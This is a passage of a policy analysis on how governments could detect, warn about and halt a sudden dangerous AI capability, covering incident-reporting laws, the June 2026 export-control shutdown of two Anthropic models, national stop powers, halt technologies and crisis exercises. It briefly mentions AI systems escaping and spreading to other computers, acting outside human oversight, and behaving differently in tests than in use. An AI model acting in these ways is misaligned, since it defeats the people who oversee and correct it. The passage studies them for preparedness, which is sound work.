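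The code goes further for models already on the market. In its report on each model, the company has to explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions arises, or if further training or new tools materially change what the model can do, the company has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". It then has to send the update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval. The conditions for an update are therefore agreed in advance, but they only require the company to revise a document. Five business days is normally a calendar week, half of the 14 days in the earlier example, and the "reasonable" time is added to that. For a model that the company has never put on the market, there is no report to update.

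The American states do have a rule for models in internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that developers with revenue above $500 million send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. If a company found the ability at a random moment in the quarter, the state would hear about it about six weeks later on average. The rule covers only assessments the company has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less.

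California and New York have different rules for sharing the summaries. California must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they aren't among the reports that its officials may send to the federal government under SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack. New York's office may share its summaries with other governmental entities, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry's safety body, describes how a developer may voluntarily, and perhaps informally, brief an agency on a novel capability. Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. This agreement covers capabilities that have not caused harm, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear.

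A legal duty to report model abilities would have drawbacks. Companies that test thoroughly would file more reports than companies that barely test, agencies would have to sort out the false alarms, and a written account of how a model breaks into hospital systems would be a target for theft. A modest version could build on SB 53, which already requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A state could require a short notice within 72 hours when a model crosses its developer's threshold, whether or not the model has been released. Developers might set high thresholds to avoid reporting, but they would have to publish them. International health law already sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting events that may become an emergency.

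These texts do not show how companies behave. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly and also told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required the report to the AI Office but may not require the next one. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So a company may report more than it has to, at least when an incident is bound to become public, while others may report less. In New York, the maximum penalty for a first missed report will be $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. California will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027 and New York in 2028, so outsiders cannot yet count how many companies filed on time.

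### Warnings between governments

If a Californian company reports an incident, the warning still has to reach other countries. The state can send the report to the US federal government, which can decide whether to tell Britain or China. The Network doesn't oblige its members to warn one another.

The United States and China are preparing a direct line for AI incident alerts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that US officials announced plans for the line in September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The line was still in development on 11 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of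 serious incidents involving either country's "superintelligence" models. He said the governments also planned to exchange good practice on testing models before release, but he gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

The wording again refers to incidents. A government might well want to warn its rival about a model that had escaped and was spreading, since both countries would suffer. It has much less reason to announce that one of its companies has just built a model able to break into any network, because that would reveal a possible weapon. The hospital model could therefore stay secret even if the line worked perfectly.

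Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China need to get used to talking before the first crisis. Operators on the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages every hour, so the equipment works and someone is always at the other end. The United States and China have had a military telephone link since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request for a call, according to the Pentagon. That was a political decision, which test messages could not have prevented. Regular use might still make such a refusal less likely. If officials exchange notices about minor incidents every month, a call is no longer alarming in itself, and each side learns what the other means by "serious".

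Other proposals would connect more countries. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, from early 2026, calls for a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's. Members would make binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign notification agreements that oblige each to respond as far as its own laws allow. The proposal follows the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in December 2025 began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people per hour, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and xAI restricted the images only in places where they were illegal.

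The Grok case is weak evidence that faster warnings are needed, though. The images were already in the news, and major governments responded within days. Those governments lacked a way to act together, a problem that the notification agreements address but the data exchange does not. A 48-hour exchange would help more with a danger that only one institute had seen, but its trigger would have to include test results as well as harm. The institutes would also need a new mandate.

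Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion centre for the United States, where government and companies would share what they know about threats. She wrote after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June over a danger that the company disputed. She argues that the two sides improvised the rules because they lacked shared facts. She expects biological threats to be harder to handle than hacking, because real attacks are rare, the government and companies have no established channel, and the most useful intelligence is highly classified.

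This fits the undiscovered emergency better than an exchange of incident data does. The developer knows what its model can do, and an intelligence agency may know who is trying to get hold of such an ability. It is hard to estimate how much time remains before the harm without both pieces of information. But a centre built around American secrets would be badly placed to warn anyone else, because its staff would need clearance to share what they learned even with other members of the Network. People outside the United States would need the warning too, since a hospital in Nairobi runs much of the same software as one in Chicago.

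## Legal texts and technical studies: who can stop a model or a field

Suppose the warning has reached every government that needs it. The hospital model is still on its developer's computers, and the managers can withhold it without asking anyone. If they won't, a government has to make them, and company promises to withhold models are not very firm. By December 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

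Most of the laws a government could use to stop a model regulate products. They apply once a model is on sale, so they do little about one that is still in training or used only by the company's own staff.

### The European Union

On paper, the European Commission has the clearest power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a company restrict access to a general-purpose model on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. It can also request new safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

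The Commission's AI Office would normally begin by asking the company for documents. If these weren't enough, it could test the model itself after consulting a board of the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the office. The office may then discuss remedies with the company before the Commission makes a formal request. The company also has a right to be heard. The AI Act takes the rules for this from general EU product law, which gives companies at least ten working days, or two calendar weeks, as long as the entire emergency in the earlier example.

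In urgent cases, the same product law lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards, so the Commission could in principle act within days, though no deadline requires it to. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only after giving it another chance to respond.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A model that only its developer's staff use is not on the market, so it cannot be withdrawn. The power is also limited to Europe. If the company withdrew the hospital model there and kept selling it elsewhere, an attacker in another country could still use it against a hospital in Lyon.

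### The United States

No federal statute lets the US government stop an AI model solely because it is dangerous, yet in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Department of Commerce barring all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

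Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one without public consultation and has often done so to block sales of chip technology to China. Using one to cut off every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

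Very few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. This is the kind of speed expected under the Leviathan argument, but the facts behind the decision remained in dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that rival models could find them without any trick.

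If Sacks was right, the government prevented a serious danger faster than any committee could have, but if Anthropic was right, other companies' models with the same ability stayed on sale after the government removed one. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills.

After about two weeks, Commerce exempted named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models had been offline for 18 days.

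#### Is using a model an export?

The legal dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic had exported. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers:

- The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.
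- Particular answers might count if they contain information needed to build something already under control, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Mere access to the running model is the weakest ground. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

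Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives further reasons why the access theory is weak. In a 2016 rule, Commerce's own export bureau explained that potential access to a technology doesn't "release" it, because the user never sees the underlying technology. Commerce could answer that a rival might collect huge numbers of a model's replies and train a copy on them, a technique called distillation. But export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The regulation cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

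#### Other federal powers

Two other emergency statutes might work. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president control dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", which, according to the Harvard essay, arguably include a model's answers.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, though the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that parts of his order went beyond the statute. The legal publication Lawfare describes the act's main powers as built for steel mills and tank factories, which makes them awkward to use in a dispute over AI safeguards. The act also lapses unless Congress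 renews it, and the extension Lawfare describes ran only through September 2026. The act might be better suited to a defensive response than to stopping a model or a field, since a president could tell software makers to put repairs for hospitals ahead of other work.

None of these powers clearly covers training. The June letter restricted internal use by cutting off access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company's American employees could have gone on using the models and training new ones. The powers over foreign dealings would be no stronger against an American company that ran the hospital model privately with American staff.

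President Trump's executive order of 2 June gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In practice, the order may come close to doing so. The testing framework that followed is voluntary "in name only", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company considering refusal would remember the letter of 12 June. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would weaken the independent detection that a decentralized system depends on.

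California and New York can only fine a company that breaks their AI laws, up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

The federal government has firmer powers to order repairs on its own computers. CISA can direct civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, as it did in 2021 for a serious one in the widely used program Log4j. It can't give the same order to a private hospital. The June executive order also provides for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

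### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or stop using it. Companies give it access to models voluntarily, and the June order showed how fragile that access is. Anthropic had worked with the institute in the weeks before Fable's release, but the order's terms applied to all foreigners and so shut out the British government's testers.

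The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets UK ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of health services, and existing law would be too slow. Ministers can use these regulations to ban specified activities and seize property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The act applies whether or not a product is on sale, so it could in principle cover a model in training or internal use. It wasn't written with AI in mind, and it applies only within the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most frontier developers and most of the largest data centres are abroad.

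A British law on AI is not imminent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### China

China's government comes closer than the others to having Hobbes's kind of authority over the companies in its territory, and it has a general system for emergencies. The Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, containment and rescue, and recovery. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. It covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society, so in principle it could apply to a dangerous AI ability before anyone is hurt.

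The government has begun to extend the system to AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" next to earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies the four phases to companies offering generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under it, companies should prepare, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. However, it is only guidance, and Zhang and colleagues consider the preparedness side underdeveloped. They also find that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, and deal much less with catastrophe.

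Binding rules cover companies that offer generative AI to the public, but not those that only develop or use it. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. For a model still in training, the closest thing to a pre-agreed trigger is a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Under the framework, the developer adds safeguards and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

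OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators soon ordered state-owned enterprises and government agencies, over which the state has direct authority, to restrict its use because of worries about data security. Other governments could restrict the use of published models in the same way, but none can give such orders to everyone who might misuse one.

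So the hospital model might be easier to stop in China than in California if officials knew about it. But the four-phase system doesn't help them learn what a company has found in its own tests, and Beijing cannot give orders to an American developer.

### What a general halt would take

A government can send police to close a data centre on its own territory. For a general halt, each government would also want to know that the others had done the same. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues what this would take. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction and favours a halt, so the institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

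The catalogue contains 35 measures. In mid-2025 it rated 15 as high in technological readiness, 12 as medium and 8 as low. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, though somebody may still have to set the measure up. "Low" means there are no working prototypes.

**Locating the computers.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Governments could trace these through manufacturers and distributors and then inspect data centres. Both methods rate high, while chips that report their own location rate low. Companies know where their own chips are, and the United States licenses some chip exports, but no international body keeps a register or inspects AI data centres. Barnett and colleagues want tracking to begin soon, because it gets harder with every untracked shipment.

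**Stopping training and use.** After a sudden capability jump, at least one dangerous model already exists, so a ban on training would come too late to stop it. Governments would have to restrict use of that model and prevent other developers from finishing their own. Data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off chips or limits on the links between them, rate high, while controls built into the chips or the software rate low. A complete shutdown is therefore much simpler than letting a data centre keep serving ordinary customers while proving that it trains nothing. But a shutdown would also cut off every hospital and bank whose AI tools run on the same machines.

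A model that has escaped is harder to stop. Investigators might trace it through its internet address and have the data centre switched off, but it might also have spread to thousands of personal computers. Barnett and colleagues list last resorts for such a case, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, but they aren't sure that even this would work.

**Checking that others have stopped.** On-site inspection is the most direct way to check. However, Chatham House's paper on the governance deadlock concludes that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no need for an international agreement when it can regulate at home. Measurements from outside the computers, such as a data centre's power use, might be easier to accept because they reveal less. Spying, which also rates high, needs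 no consent and already exists. In a two-week emergency, governments would probably have to rely on it for most of their checking.

**Reversing the measure.** Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured, but none of their 35 measures covers how to lift one. Restarting is technically easy, since a company can reload a model from stored weights, and developers routinely save training runs partway through. Agreeing on when to restart is harder. In June, one department could restore Fable by withdrawing its own letter. If several governments joined a halt, each would need to agree to lift it, and any that restarted early would gain an advantage.

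Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the combined technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI an "Off Switch". They argue that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still want the ability to do so. Their list of unanswered research questions includes which emergency plan would suit governments and companies.

Two shortcuts avoid some of this machinery. Governments could stop production of advanced chips, which are made in a few dozen factories that rivals can watch relatively easily. This would slow future models but leave existing chips running, so it wouldn't help within two weeks. States could also threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This would let them enforce limits without a higher authority, but Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high. The proposal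 also requires each side to see what the other is building.

### Proposals for deciding together

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway led a call for states to prepare to act together. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the day after the call was published (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and Komaitis counted more than 30 countries by mid-October.

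A body like this would help in an emergency, when the next summit may be months away. But it would only convene governments, not make decisions for them. The text also doesn't specify who determines that a model has crossed a threshold, and no current law would ensure that such a body learned of the hospital model. The United States, China and the UK were not among the first signatories, which included only five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

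A UN special summit on AI safety met in Barbados on 23 November, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The main message, as a Finnish ministry described it, was that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly. That message does not include a procedure for emergencies.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could bind the governments that matter most for a halt. As announced, it would mainly improve detection and warning, and it doesn't yet name anyone who could order a stop.

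Chatham House recommends drafting modular agreements before a crisis that define unacceptable risks and that governments can adopt quickly. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes formal crisis mandates and having governments decide in advance which conditions trigger their emergency powers, subject to democratic control. Technical tools would also have to be ready, including procedures for shutting down a model and distributing fixes.

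Drafting a treaty in advance shortens negotiation, but governments must still agree to it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it came into force in October. That was very fast for a treaty but would be far too slow here. Even with a finished text, Washington and Beijing would have to decide to sign it during the emergency, when each might suspect the other of exploiting the pause. A treaty that both had already ratified, with the halt tied to an agreed test result, would leave much less to settle in those two weeks, but it would be difficult to get two rivals to accept it when there is no emergency.

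### Who can order what

| Body | Single-developer stop | General halt | Defensive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, including in training and internal use, unless the weights are public | Its own systems only | Can warn software makers and give defenders early access |
| European Commission | Can request withdrawal or recall in the EU and fine a refusal; no power before a model is on the market | No | Can request safeguards from the provider |
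| US government | Did so by export-control letter in June 2026, on disputed grounds; no clear power over training | Could write to every American developer, on the same grounds | Can order repairs in federal agencies |
| UK government | The institute cannot; ministers could try emergency regulations, including for training and internal use in the UK | No | Emergency regulations within the UK |
| Chinese government | Yes for public services; for training and internal use, emergency powers that are untested on AI | Chinese developers only | Can mobilise companies and local governments |
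| United States and China jointly | Each at home | Possible in practice, but no agreement or inspections exist | Could exchange warnings once their direct line works |
| The Network | No | No | No; members can share test methods |
| Body proposed in September 2026 | No | Could convene states but not order a halt | No |

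## Planning studies and crisis exercises

A minister may have the legal power to stop a model but not know which official to call, which data centres hold copies, or what else will fail when the machines are switched off. Planners look for such gaps by imagining a crisis and asking who would do what. Their results are judgements about events that haven't happened, so they are weaker evidence than a statute, but statutes don't cover most of these practical questions.

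### Which government capabilities a crisis would need

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the top-ranked ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this works badly for AI because experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. They ask what a government would need to be able to do across many imagined crises, without guessing which is most likely.

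They first choose scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-aided biological threats and AI-aided cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no conditions. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, taking the more severe where several fitted. This method makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever they already fear. Of the 15 scenarios behind a 2007 American list of emergency capabilities, 12 involved terrorism.

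A government capability, in this scheme, is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. The team rates each one against each scenario with five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?
- How effective is it, on a three-point scale from negligible to major?
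- How bad are its side effects, on a three-point scale from money and effort to lasting harm, or harm to people who were barely at risk?

A government then picks a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and has no severe side effects. Another might count only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis.

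Under most of the rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. When only decisive measures counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other measure. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but is rarely decisive. This is a mixed result for decentralized governance, because a network can offer coordination, but containment requires someone with power over the machines.

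In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each of the 12 is in place with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them are in place in only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of cases. At 0.9, the figure is 28%. A network can fill some gaps by pooling, since one member's laboratory can analyse a model for everybody. But if the model is running in a country whose government has no power to close a data centre, the other members' powers don't help. A central authority that lacked one of the 12 would fail too, though a single planner would probably notice the gap more easily.

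The numbers deserve little weight so far, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and used its own members as raters. Twelve is also the maximum, and the biological scenarios needed few. The third question treats a response as either a success or a failure, when in practice an incomplete response might still prevent half the damage.

The gap in preparation also differs between classes of crisis. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the ratings showed a capability that the crisis required and a government could not improvise, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. That is mildly good news for the hospital case, where computer security teams already exist. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking beforehand which contacts with companies and allied regulators work. They cite Chatham House, which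 found that people built these networks only after the crisis had begun in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

Britain has done some of this preparation, but it treats AI mainly as a slow-moving problem. A Cabinet Office minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the national risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, while a separate register in the science department includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parallel Parliament also records that an MP asked which mechanisms coordinate preparedness for such scenarios across government. The science minister described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million in grants, but named no response plan or exercise. Britain may still have a plan, since governments keep some of them secret.

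### When does an incident become an emergency?

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied loss of control as a separate topic. In its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to this or which warning signs matter most. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

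They also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation among the companies' safety frameworks. A developer that notices odd behaviour and a ministry that hears of it two days later could both reasonably treat it as routine. That delay could give the system time to gain control of substantial resources, after which containment may not work. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

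Mengesha calls the wider problem a coordination gap. Developers' policies focus on preventing disasters and hardly mention how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. This is partly because a company that prepares for a shared emergency pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits. Vague plans also give its managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

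Mengesha's proposed shared registry of if-then plans would also record the reasoning from a warning sign to a decision. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, and staff would compare the answers. In the hospital case, staff might find that the developer plans to alert software makers directly, while the software makers expect a government agency to alert them. They might also find that six developers have each promised to pause once the other five do, so none would pause first.

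Finding such a deadlock in advance doesn't resolve it. Mengesha accepts that the ideal remedy would be strong institutions that can verify and enforce commitments, which concedes a good deal to the Leviathan argument. The registry's defence is that it should be compared with today's arrangements, not with an ideal authority that nobody has built. This seems fair for companies in one country, but it is harder to imagine Washington and Beijing filing honest plans for a model that either might want as a weapon.

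### Exercises with officials and experts

In a tabletop exercise, people play assigned roles in an unfolding scenario and have little time to act. These exercises are good at exposing missing roles and powers, because a player who wants to give an order soon has to ask who is entitled to give it. They are a poor guide to how people behave when the stakes are real, because no player risks losing an election or a company, and the organisers decide what happens next.

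*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, the AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country. At each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities, few safeguards and published weights appeared, and the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer no longer mattered much.

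The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to share. Moving against the developer meant admitting that their own government had backed the wrong company. They wanted help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The lack of a threshold matches the earlier RAND finding, though van Soest and Zakaria worked on both projects, so the two findings aren't fully independent. The officials were playing a cabinet, which has plenty of authority at home, but they still argued about what was happening.

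*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which the difficulty was working out who was behind an attack. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025. Players advised the US president as members of the National Security Council after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

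In the first turn, the players couldn't settle on a main response. They wanted to mobilise around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if an AI had escaped, and they couldn't do both. They could agree on measures that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand.

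So a body advising a single commander-in-chief got stuck because it lacked information, which more power would not have supplied. The missing shutdown powers support the Leviathan argument, at least within one country. But only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one run had just one official among its 12 players. Players may also underrate improvisation. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 used export law to take two models offline, which few people would have thought of in an exercise. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of the missing tools supplied. It would also be useful to time groups with and without a pre-agreed trigger, since none of these exercises has compared the two.

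In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a later exercise in the series, on biology, which they ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone had accidentally released a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and states and other groups were racing to get similar weapons. The players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

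Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, comes closer to the problem of a general halt. Its players act as governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, each lasting four to five hours. In these games, cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down, and government policy was mostly slow and reactive.

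The games tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Strong governments could control their own companies, but that left two armed rivals with no authority above them. The evidence is what three facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer. Because of this, and because the designers had built the game around a race, we can't use this evidence to estimate how often real governments would race.

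The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, at a symposium for people from government, industry and universities. The players represented US agencies and China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference. The organisers did not publish the players' decisions, but one participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

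Governments have run exercises of their own, mostly on computer security. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from the US government, foreign governments and companies spent four hours practising how to pass information between government and industry during an AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The organisers kept the details of the incident secret. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two such exercises. On 27 April 2026, 14 technology and security executives joined officials at the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, but its purpose was to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

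CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyber defence game that members of two House committees played on 21 July 2026. They faced an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. Over three moves, the American team spread a fixed budget of defences across ten kinds of target. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, then moved on to logistics software that the team had left exposed. The scenario is a deliberate attack by a state, so it bears only indirectly on a sudden capability jump. It suggests that a single defender with a limited budget also leaves gaps, and that an attacker can find them quickly.

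*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also privately worked through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or power. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams practise a range of scenarios and said it doesn't regard them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes focuses on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. In the hospital case, that would matter in the months afterwards but not in the first two weeks.

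## Historical evidence: pandemics

Governments facing outbreaks of new diseases have been in much the same position as players in crisis exercises, with an uncertain threat, little time and a warning from a body that cannot give them orders. In outbreaks, that body is the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Its alarm system is far more developed than anything that exists for AI.

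### How the International Health Regulations work

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, including all 194 members of the WHO, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Each country names a national focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour, and the WHO keeps its own contact points on duty. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an unusual and urgent event after learning of it. If it may be a "public health emergency of international concern", they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

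Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the WHO of an event that meets any two of four conditions: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A few diseases, including smallpox and any new subtype of influenza, must always be reported. Agreeing on these triggers in advance leaves less room for argument about when to give a warning.

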